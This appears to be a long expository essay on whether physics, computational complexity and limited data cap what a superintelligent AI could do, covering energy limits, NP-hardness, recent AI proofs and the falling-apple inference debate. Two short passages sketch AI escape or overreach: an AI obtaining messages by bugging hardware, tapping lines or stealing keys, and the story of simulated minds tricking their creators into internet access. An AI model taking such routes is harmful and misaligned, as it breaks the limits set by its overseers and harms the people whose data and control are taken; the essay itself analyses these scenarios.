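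The speed of light is a much more practical limit. The H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, ticks 1.83 billion times a second, and light travels only 16 centimeters in one tick (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). Parts of a machine that are farther apart can't respond to each other within a tick. Light takes about 43 milliseconds to travel a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, which is about 12 hours of thinking time for the AI scientists in MIRI's example, who think a million times faster than people. A mind that fast has to be compact, or else work as separate parts that wait a long time for each other's messages.

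### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd calculated the physical limits of a one-kilogram, one-liter computer. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. The maximum rate of 4E/h is then 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, compared with about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second for an H100. Lloyd estimated the maximum memory at about 2 × 10³¹ bits, based on the number of states the kilogram could take if it turned entirely into radiation. This is far below Bekenstein's bound.

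Nobody could build this machine. In an ordinary computer, nearly all the energy stays in the mass of the atoms and isn't used for computing. Lloyd's computer uses all of it, so its memory would be a gas of particles at around 600 million degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Its builders would have to contain this gas in a liter and control its state exactly. Correcting errors would produce more heat, because it means getting rid of the wrong bits. Even with only one error in ten billion operations, the machine would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun produces, through the surface of a one-liter box.

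Most of the machine's parts would also have to work separately, because a signal would take about ten billion times as long to cross it as a bit takes to flip. Squeezing the machine's kilogram of matter into a black hole would solve that problem, but by Lloyd's estimate the hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

Lloyd also considers a less extreme version that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and uses ordinary electromagnetic forces to flip the bits. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, but he warns that reading its memory one bit at a time could take thousands of years. Heat is an even bigger problem. If every operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The machine would have to be almost perfectly reversible, and nobody knows how to make one. These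 numbers are strict upper limits, and a real machine could fall short of them by a factor of 10²⁰ and still be far faster than anything that exists.

### What the brain does with twenty watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses this figure to show how inefficient current AI is by comparison. At Landauer's minimum, 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. Estimates of the brain's actual computation are much lower. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written at length about the brain as a computer, suggests that it performs perhaps 10¹⁴ operations per second at its synapses, the connections through which neurons affect each other. He thinks this might be equivalent to 10¹⁶ operations per second on a chip.

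On the lower figure, each synaptic operation uses enough energy for 70 million erasures. Nobody knows how many erasures such an operation requires, so nobody can say how wasteful that is. In a passage that Cannell quotes, Yudkowsky estimates that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Each stretch of nerve fiber has to pump thousands of ions across its membrane before it can carry another signal, and he infers that someone could build a mind far more efficient than ours.

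The brain's efficiency matters to Cannell because it affects how much hardware could still improve after AI matches the brain. If the brain is a million times less efficient than physics allows, hardware could keep improving at past rates for perhaps two more decades, or improve much faster if AI systems design it. If the brain is already close to the physical limits, a machine that matches its efficiency has little room left to improve.

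### Is the brain already close to the limit?

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the brain is near the physical limit of energy efficiency, once reliability and wiring are counted. A bit needs an energy barrier to stop random thermal motion from flipping it. With a barrier of 0.02 electronvolts, roughly Landauer's minimum, a switch at room temperature is wrong nearly half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong about 1% of the time. Cannell takes 1 electronvolt, about 50 times Landauer's minimum, as the energy needed for a reliable bit. Even at that energy, a 2021 graphics chip with the smallest conceivable transistors would make about two errors a month.

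Wires use energy as well. Cannell estimates that a signal in an ordinary wire or nerve fiber loses roughly one bit's worth of energy for every nanometer it travels, and both brains and chips consist mostly of wiring. The whole brain's wiring needs about 1 watt by this estimate. Its synapses need another 0.1 to 1 watt, because each does something like an 8-bit multiplication by moving many charged particles, and greater precision takes more of them. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts and concludes that it is within a factor of ten or so of the limit for a machine of its size.

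DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that these limits come from engineering, not thermodynamics. A machine may need 1 electronvolt to hold a bit securely, but it can recover nearly all of that energy when it erases the bit. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using at most 0.32 electronvolts, the energy needed to erase their 16 bits, whereas DaemonicSigil puts Cannell's figure for the synapse at about 6,000 electronvolts. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

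The bead experiment supports DaemonicSigil on the physics. Bérut and colleagues held their bead with an energy barrier more than ten times Landauer's minimum, but the heat from erasing came down to the minimum. The experiment also supports Cannell's doubts about practicality, because each erasure took several seconds, while a transistor switches in about a ten-billionth of a second.

Cannell answered that brains and all conventional computers dissipate the barrier energy, and that almost nobody works on machines that would recover it. He also agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". With that qualification, I expect little disagreement about the physics.

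Researchers still disagree about which limit matters. Cannell's limit applies to an AI system that has to run on the chips people already make, but a system that could invent new kinds of hardware faces only the physical limit.

Other readers questioned whether efficiency matters so much. One pointed out that an AI developer who wants more computing can buy more chips, and Cannell replied that factories take a long time to expand. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* thought the important step was finding algorithms as capable as the brain's, whatever the hardware. Another asked about Einstein, whose brain presumably used about as many watts as anyone else's. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates the differences between scientists. That may be true, but the remaining differences still don't come from extra power.

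### How much better chips can get

Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for conventional chips directly. They looked at 4-bit arithmetic, which uses little energy and is precise enough for some work with neural networks, and added up three uses of energy. A reliable transistor must give off between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules each time it switches, and one arithmetic operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. Charging the wires takes energy in proportion to their length and to the square of the voltage, and the capacitance of a centimeter of wire has hardly changed in a decade or two. Transistors also leak current when idle.

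Together these energy requirements limit chips to about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, roughly 200 times what they achieved in 2023. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it did over the preceding 15 years, chips will reach this limit in the mid-2040s. The estimate of the limit is rough because the range for transistors alone spans a factor of more than 3,000. The estimate also excludes reversible designs.

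The gap to Landauer's minimum is much greater. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) estimates that a modern logic operation typically releases 100,000 times the minimum heat, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range from a thousand to a million times. *Photons = Tokens* also says that AI hardware is at least 10¹⁹ times less efficient than physics allows, but this figure compares all the energy used to produce one token (a word or part of a word) with the minimum energy needed to erase about a dozen bits. That comparison would be fair only if the token could be produced without the computation that leads to it.

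It is uncertain how chips at the conventional limit would compare with the brain, mainly because nobody knows how much computing the brain does. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) rates the brain as roughly 30 to 3,000 times more efficient than current AI hardware. If chips improved 200-fold, they would be somewhere between six times more efficient than the brain and sixteen times less efficient. By Cannell's figures, they would do 5 to 500 times as much computing per joule as the brain. Neither comparison comes near a factor of a million, so Cannell seems to be right about conventional hardware.

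### Transistors and neurons

An efficient brain can still be slow. A machine that uses as much energy per thought as a person does can think 10,000 times faster if it draws 10,000 times the power. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that machines could think much faster than people. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons, by their account, fire only about a hundred times, a ratio of at least ten million. Even if doing the work of a single spike, the brief electrical pulse of a firing neuron, took 1,000 transistor operations one after another, the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person.

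The thousand steps cover only the signal that a spike carries. Yudkowsky and Soares say they leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if it took well over a thousand steps in series. That seems reasonable. A neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses, but a circuit can add 10,000 numbers in 14 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Its speed depends on the longest chain of steps, however many transistors work in parallel.

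Memory is a more serious difficulty. The simplest machine in their illustration has its rules wired in, so, as they note, it couldn't learn. A machine that learns has to store the strengths of its connections and keep reading them. Cannell calculates that a graphics chip from 2021 had enough arithmetic for a brain-sized network but less than a thousandth of the memory it would need. Fetching all the connection strengths a hundred times a second from memory a few centimeters away would take about 300 kilowatts. Doing so 10,000 times faster would take 3 gigawatts, the output of several large power plants. If the memory were located where the computing happens, as it is in a brain, Cannell's scaling implies that the machine would need only about 100 kilowatts at that speed.

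He also calculates that a brain running a million times faster, if it stayed the same size, would use 10 megawatts and get hotter than the surface of the Sun. At a 10,000-fold speedup, the hundredth of a second between spikes shrinks to a microsecond, in which light travels 300 meters, so the machine could fill a building and have plenty of room for cooling. At a millionfold speedup, the distance is 3 meters, and cooling becomes much harder.

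Yudkowsky also argues that a machine able to do a billion steps in a row should need fewer steps in total than a brain, which manages about a hundred a second. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one by doing the parallel steps one at a time, but a parallel machine can't always speed up a long chain of steps. Cannell objects that a purely serial program would leave most of a chip's nearly 100 billion transistors idle, and that the successful AI systems work in parallel. He still accepts that AI can run much faster than people if someone pays for enormous resources, and notes that language models already train at many thousands of times human speed. The 10,000-fold figure holds up well as a claim about what physics permits, though it doesn't describe any existing system.

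### Room above the brain

Physics therefore leaves a lot of room for machines to think faster and to do more thinking in total, but much less room to do more thinking per joule as long as chips stay conventional. Sotala recounts Bostrom's distinction between a speed superintelligence, which thinks faster than people, a collective one, made up of many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. The physical bounds apply most directly to the first two, because they limit the number of operations and don't measure how well a system chooses them. How much extra computation improves performance depends on the task. Even Lloyd's computer could only draw at tic-tac-toe against a careful player, and some search problems have so many candidate solutions that 10⁵⁰ operations per second wouldn't be enough to check them all.

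The bounds also apply only to what happens inside the machine, but which goals it can achieve depends on events outside it. For example, a laboratory test that takes a day still takes a day when a faster machine orders it.

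## Problems too hard to compute

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that extra computing power makes little difference. Suppose a government wants the best combination of projects from a list of n, and the projects affect one another. A road, for example, is worth more if a port is built and less if a railway is, so the government can't judge each project separately. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations. A computer that checks a quadrillion combinations per second would take less than a day to check them all for 66 projects, but about 40 million years for 100.

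Making the computer a million times faster raises the number of projects it can handle in a day from 66 to 86. Each extra project doubles the work, and a million is only about twenty doublings. Even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, at the limit of what physics allows, would get no further than 184. Speed is worth far more when the cost grows as a power of n:

| Steps needed for n items | Largest n in a day at a quadrillion steps per second | Largest n in a day on a machine a million times faster |
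|---|---|---|
| n² | 9.3 billion | 9.3 trillion |
| n³ | 4.4 million | 440 million |
| 2ⁿ | 66 | 86 |

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used this kind of arithmetic against predictions that AI will quickly make itself far more intelligent. He wrote that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly", and that designing minds may be one of them. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as capable as the team that built it could design a mind only about 1.4 times as capable as the team, or 70% as capable as the AI itself. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so the jobs of people who work on them are safe, at least for now.

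The essayist Gwern quotes both of them in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and spells out the argument they seem to rely on. On this argument, most tasks that need intelligence are computationally hard, so even the best agent solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals, gains only slightly more from doing so, and changes little in the long run. Gwern considers each step questionable or false. One reply to Naam's 70% is that the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100% as capable. But a copy is no improvement, so this reply doesn't settle how steeply the difficulty of improvement rises.

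### What makes a problem NP-hard

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, explains hardness with an example from Facebook. An employee has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. The employee can easily check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but there are far too many groups to try, and nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying them all.

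Computer scientists call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve this fast, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check this fast. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding large groups of mutual friends and finding the shortest tour through a list of cities are both NP-hard.

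The standard example is 3-SAT. A hospital might have staffing rules such as "Ana works Monday, or Ben works Monday, or Chen doesn't work Tuesday." Each rule joins three yes-or-no facts, or their negations, with "or", and the hospital wants to know whether any schedule satisfies every rule. With n facts there are 2ⁿ schedules. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of them. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. Most researchers believe it doesn't, but nobody has proved this.

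### Why people solve hard problems anyway

NP-hardness concerns methods that must be fast on every input, including the hardest. The inputs people have in practice may be much easier. Researchers have found the exact shortest tour through 85,900 cities, even though the number of possible orders has more than 380,000 digits. Gwern also cites a planning program that converted a benchmark problem about satellites into a SAT problem with nearly 20 million variables and solved it in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time spent on the conversion.

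This is Gwern's strongest reply, because it rests on planning and routing problems that people have already solved. But those successes don't guarantee that the next problem can be solved. SAT solvers sometimes get stuck, and an opponent who controls the input can deliberately choose a hard one.

An approximate answer is often good enough. By 2007 researchers had found a tour through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, which is close enough for a shipping company. But this example also supports the critics' case, because no system, however intelligent, could shorten that tour by more than 0.05%.

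Some problems are also hard to approximate. Suppose a city wants as few cameras as possible on its street corners, with a camera on at least one end of every street. A simple method is to pick any street without a camera, put one at each end, and repeat until every street has one. This never uses more than twice the minimum. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) gave this as a case where researchers expected no fast method to guarantee a noticeably better result, though their reasons depended on unproved assumptions, including the Unique Games Conjecture. An OpenAI model has since proved the conjecture, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports, so the limit now depends only on P and NP being different. On a real street map, a program may still do much better than the guarantee.

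Complexity theory also leaves out how long each step takes. Gwern points out that better code and specialized chips can speed up the same method by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold speedup lets an n³ method handle ten times as many items, but it lets a 2ⁿ method handle only about ten more. This reply is therefore weak when running time is truly exponential, and so is Gwern's suggestion that a powerful agent could acquire more computers.

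A problem that no amount of computing speed would solve can sometimes be replaced with an easier one. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but its owner can put lines or barcode tags on the floor so that it can always determine its location. Intelligence probably matters most in changing the problem, because somebody has to notice that an easier one will do. The owner also needs the power to mark the floor.

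To win a contest, a player needs only to do better than the opponent, so a chess program can win even though nobody can compute perfect play. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches, though the true figure would be somewhat different because ratings count a draw as half a win. A small edge can decide a race or an auction, but getting a drug 1% closer to working doesn't produce a working drug.

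Computational hardness limits people too. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist whom Gwern quotes, points out that P ≠ NP might well apply to human brains, and that robots trying to defeat humanity would need only better rules of thumb than ours. We can't tell from a hardness result how far people fall short of the best possible performance on a task, even when it proves that this limit is low.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis falls

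The objection depends on hard problems taking exponentially many steps, which P ≠ NP wouldn't prove. It would mean only that no fixed power of the problem's size is enough steps, and many growth rates lie between powers and exponentials. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. The best method known in the summer of 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. At that rate the work doubles with every 2.6 variables, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about 52 more variables in the same time.

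On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal version of its model Claude had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. Both algorithms can also count all the solutions, and both companies had the result checked in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step of a proof.

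The new algorithms take subexponential time, which means that the ratio of the exponent to n shrinks toward zero as n grows. Some subexponential running times are very manageable. With an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps, the computer in the first example could handle about 4,400 projects in a day, and a machine a million times faster could handle about 7,400.

OpenAI's algorithm is nowhere near that good. Its cost, as Fortnow gives it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is roughly

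2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. To see how slowly this improves on 2ⁿ, take C = 1 and logarithms to base 2. With 65,536 variables, log n is 16, so √(log n) and log log n are both 4. The exponent is then simply n, and the algorithm saves nothing. The exponent doesn't fall to n/2 until n reaches 2^256, a number with 78 digits.

The actual algorithm is even further from being useful. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider uses OpenAI's own parameters to calculate when the algorithm stops trying every possibility. The version with the best bound stops only for inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Practical SAT solvers instead guess values until they hit a contradiction, then record what caused it so that they never repeat the mistake. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow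 predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat them.

The refutation also leaves other hard problems as hard as before. The best exact methods for finding the shortest tour of n cities still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. Computational Complexity explains that translating a tour problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the time saving disappears.

It matters to the debate mainly as evidence about unproved limits. In 2016 Fortnow listed a stronger version of the hypothesis among the assumptions that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove soon. That version has now been disproved too. Researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard. For example, they argued that nobody could find groups of mutual friends much faster than by trying every possible group. Those conclusions may still be true, but the two hypotheses no longer support them.

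Part of the case for P ≠ NP is similar. Gasarch's list of reasons, which he wrote about two years earlier and published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), begins with the many people who have tried and failed to find a fast method for SAT. That reason should carry less weight after October 2026, when a long record of human failure turned out to be a poor guide to what an AI system could find. The refutation doesn't affect another reason, which Gasarch finds more compelling, that a fast method for SAT would bring fast methods for everything in NP. P versus NP remains open, and in December 2026 Fortnow told anyone expecting AI to settle it soon "don't hold your breath".

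### Linear programming

Many planning problems are not hard in this sense. A bakery that wants the most profitable mix of bread and cake from limited flour and oven time has to solve a linear program, which means maximizing a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. (Requiring whole numbers of cakes makes it an integer program, and integer programming is NP-hard in general.) Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time. But the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the data, and nobody knew whether that was avoidable.

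OpenAI answered the question, one of the biggest open questions in optimization, on November 24, 2026 with a strongly polynomial algorithm. The limit on how many arithmetic operations it needs depends only on the number of variables and constraints. If the bakery measures its flour to ten decimal places instead of two, each multiplication takes longer, but the limit on the number of multiplications stays the same. The algorithm probably makes little difference to the bakery, whose software already found the best plan.

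OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. The conjecture held that a route of polynomial length connects any two corners. OpenAI found solids where some corners have no such route between them, so the textbook simplex method can't be fast on every problem.

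Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, thinks the result has limited practical relevance. The smallest counterexample has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and practical solvers don't use the textbook algorithm unchanged. Among other tricks, they shift the constraints slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time. These shifts are an example of Gwern's point about changing the problem.

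Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, lists a further result: the first known polynomial-time method for finding the best strategy in a class of two-player games that may involve chance but have no hidden information. The method's running time is polynomial in the size of the game's full description, but a full description of chess would have to list every position, so perfect chess remains out of reach.

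### Limits with a proof

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

Suppose somebody had written such a program, called H. A programmer could then use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program, uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. Now give D its own text. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops, so H is wrong either way. The argument doesn't depend on how fast or intelligent H is, so it applies to a superintelligence running on Lloyd's computer. Mathematicians call a problem undecidable if no program can solve it correctly for every input.

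Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost any question about what a program computes. No program can determine, for every possible piece of software, whether it will ever output a certain sentence. But engineers rarely need an answer that covers all software. A loop that runs exactly ten times will stop, and a careful designer can write programs whose behavior is easy to prove. A real computer also has finite memory, so in principle one could watch it until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. That makes the problem decidable, but even 300 bits of memory have 2^300 possible states, so the time this could take again grows exponentially.

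AI systems have recently proved limits on computation as well as removing them. In November 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had long regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table. If the table records which of n workers can do which of n jobs, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the proofs show no polynomial-sized circuit that only adds and multiplies can compute the permanent. But a manager needs only one workable assignment, which computers can find quickly.

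Matrix multiplication accounts for much of the computation in neural networks. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps to multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced this to roughly n^2.25 in October 2026 and proved in November that this exponent is optimal for circuits that add and multiply. Better chips can still make each step faster.

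### Which goals hardness blocks

In a Computational Complexity post, Fortnow describes Optiland, his name for a world with most of the benefits of P = NP. He asks what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that other methods can't already do. One traditional answer was mathematics, because if P equaled NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short formal proof. AI systems now find proofs of famous conjectures without P = NP. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems. According to Computational Complexity, this was under 10% of the problems the system had received. The rest may have no short proofs, or the system may not have been good enough to find them.

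Encryption is the clearest case where computational hardness does block a goal, because its designers choose problems that are hard for almost every key. An attacker therefore can't rely on typical cases being easy, as they are for other problems. An approximate answer doesn't help either, because a nearly correct key generally reveals nothing. A machine that tried 10²¹ keys per second would still need about 11 billion years to try every 128-bit key, and each added bit doubles the attacker's work while adding almost none for the user. This limit is a conjecture, and P ≠ NP alone wouldn't prove it, because encryption needs typical keys to be hard to find, not just the worst ones.

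When a problem is too hard to compute, an AI system can still reach its goal by changing the problem. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has obtained secrets without any mathematical breakthrough. It planted bugs in computers on their way through the mail, tapped private fiber-optic lines between data centers, and obtained keys through legal orders or theft. An AI system whose goal was to read someone's messages could try the same methods, which depend much more on access and other people than on computing.

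## How much can be inferred from a few observations

No amount of computing can recover an answer that the data don't contain. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a computer scientist who writes as OneManyNone, gives the example of someone who has three siblings and tells you only that the first is male and the second is female. Even a superintelligence couldn't work out the sex of the third, because the statement fits a brother and a sister equally well. People accept that such limits exist but disagree about how soon a very intelligent system would run into them.

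### The message in the stars

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale. One night the stars start to flicker, one each second, and each gets brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The changes can be read as ones and zeros that form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns with 32 bits in each cell, about 4.2 million bits in all. The grid takes a month and a half to arrive, and then nothing happens for ten years.

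Scientists spend those years looking for rules that predict one part of the grid from another. To test a theory, they show gifted students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' own models predict the other 224. The two theories that survive are that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton, a system of cells that change step by step according to fixed rules. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and look nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. The third grid forces a major revision of the physics people had worked out, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

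The senders turn out to be aliens who are not very intelligent, and the people are living in a simulation on the aliens' computer. The people trick the aliens into giving them internet access and have machines built out of proteins. From the first conversation to the finished machines, this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. The story is an analogy in which the humans represent an AI and the aliens represent us.

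Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. A Bayesian system gives every hypothesis a probability and revises it by the rules of probability as data come in. Yudkowsky allows that the system might rank general relativity below Newtonian mechanics, but says it would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that the system might even guess the theory from the first frame, if it also saw a bent blade of grass.

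The third frame matters because an observer needs three positions to detect acceleration. At 30 frames per second, an apple released in the first frame has fallen about half a centimeter by the second and 2.2 centimeters by the third.

The story supports a weaker claim than the one about the apple. Its scientists already know the mathematics, physics and biology of their own world, while most readers have assumed that the webcam system knows only what it sees. The best minds on the planet also spent ten years unable to decide between the two theories of the first grid, and could do so almost at once when they saw the second.

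### What one bit can rule out

Yudkowsky agrees that finite data can teach only so much. His rule is that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of p predict that the next bit will be a 1, and the rest predict a 0. A 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates 1 − p. A 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The expected loss is

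p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which is largest when p is one half, and then equals one half. A surprising bit may eliminate 99% of the probability, but such a bit arrives only 1% of the time. At best, twenty bits can narrow a million equally likely hypotheses down to about one.

This is a generous limit. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits, more than the whole first grid in the story. The laws of physics can be written in far fewer. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimated that a program for all known physics would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and guessed that the shortest such program might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. One participant in the apple debate attributed an estimate of about 500 bits to Yudkowsky. Even if the laws take 16,000 bits, a single frame contains hundreds of times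 as many.

But most of those bits are about things other than what is being inferred. Much of the information in a picture of an apple, for example, is about the spots on its skin and the position of the lamp. Yudkowsky himself points out that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

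### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard for the best possible use of data is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Like AIXI, it starts with every computable hypothesis and gives each a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest program in bits. The probability of seeing data x is then

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

where ν(x) is the probability that hypothesis ν gives to x. To predict the next bit, the method compares M for the data followed by a 1 with M for the data followed by a 0.

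Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe Solomonoff induction as a combination of two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and Occam's razor favors the simplest. In one of their examples, your watch shows one o'clock. It may be one o'clock, or it may be three o'clock and the watch is two hours slow. Both explanations fit, so Epicurus would keep both, but people don't give them equal weight. If the second takes ten more bits to describe, Solomonoff induction makes it 1,024 times less likely.

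The method learns fast. In a world without randomness that follows a program of K bits, it gives less than a 50% chance to the bit that actually comes next at most K times. Each time this happens, more than half of the weight was on hypotheses that the new bit rules out, so eliminating them more than doubles the true program's share. That share was at least 2^(−K) at the start and can't go above 1, so it can double at most K times. If the world takes 16,000 bits to describe, the method makes at most 16,000 such mistakes, however long it runs. Solomonoff proved a similar bound for worlds with randomness. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (1999) calls that bound the key result justifying the method for long, simple sequences.

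However, the bound only counts bad predictions. It doesn't guarantee that the method will find the true law, because two different laws may predict the same observations. For any two hypotheses A and B, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

If A and B predict the data equally well, the last factor is 1, and the data don't change their relative probability. If you look at your watch a hundred more times without checking another clock, a slow watch will still be 1,024 times less likely than a correct one.

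### Two apples in front of a webcam

titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, attacked Yudkowsky's claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). On titotal's reading, a system that had seen three frames and nothing else would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of its list. After one frame of an apple and one of grass, it would give general relativity a fairly high probability.

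According to the post, a system can learn a lot from even a few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near the middle of the red patch move farther than points near its edge, and markings disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. A system could infer from this that the patch is a solid, three-dimensional object, and a third frame could show that it accelerates. But later frames mostly repeat earlier ones, so frame 2,001 adds almost nothing. A better camera wouldn't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on records no more about the world than a cheap one.

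Some facts about gravity are also far too small for a webcam to detect. Newton's law says that all masses attract each other, but two apples that fall side by side don't visibly move together. Suppose each has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and they are half a meter apart. The force between them is

F = Gm₁m₂/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing the force by each apple's mass of 0.1 kilograms gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ meters per second squared. If nothing else acted on them, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometers in ten seconds, and they would take a little over a day to meet. The post's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small, so its estimate of the time to meet is five days. Its conclusion still holds, because 1.3 nanometers is about a millionth of a pixel if each pixel covers a millimeter. In the fifteenth of a second that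 three frames cover, each apple would move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom.

A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times the gravitational force between the two apples. More video might average out random gusts, but two apples next to each other also change the airflow around them, which could push them together every time. A system that had never heard of wind couldn't separate that push from gravity.

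Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a room in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead balls and specially built equipment as well as the intelligence to design the experiment. He hung a rod with a small ball at each end from a thin wire, placed lead balls of about 160 kilograms near the small ones, and measured how far the rod turned. At the same distance, a ball that heavy pulls 1,600 times as hard as an apple. An enclosure kept out drafts. Cavendish could also move the heavy balls to the other side of the small ones, which reversed their pull but left most other disturbances unchanged.

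### Theories that fit the same frames

Even a perfect recording of the falling apple would fit many theories. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or things might accelerate unless something stops them. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture more than 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, so titotal thinks Occam's razor counts heavily against it.

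The frames also can't show how gravity changes with distance. As the apple falls one meter toward the Earth, gravity gets stronger by about three parts in ten million under an inverse-square law and about five parts in ten million under an inverse-cube law. A commenter on the post defended the inverse-square law as the natural guess in three dimensions, since an influence that spreads out evenly weakens in proportion to the area of a sphere. titotal agreed that the law would be worth considering, but pointed out that three frames contain no evidence that gravity varies with distance.

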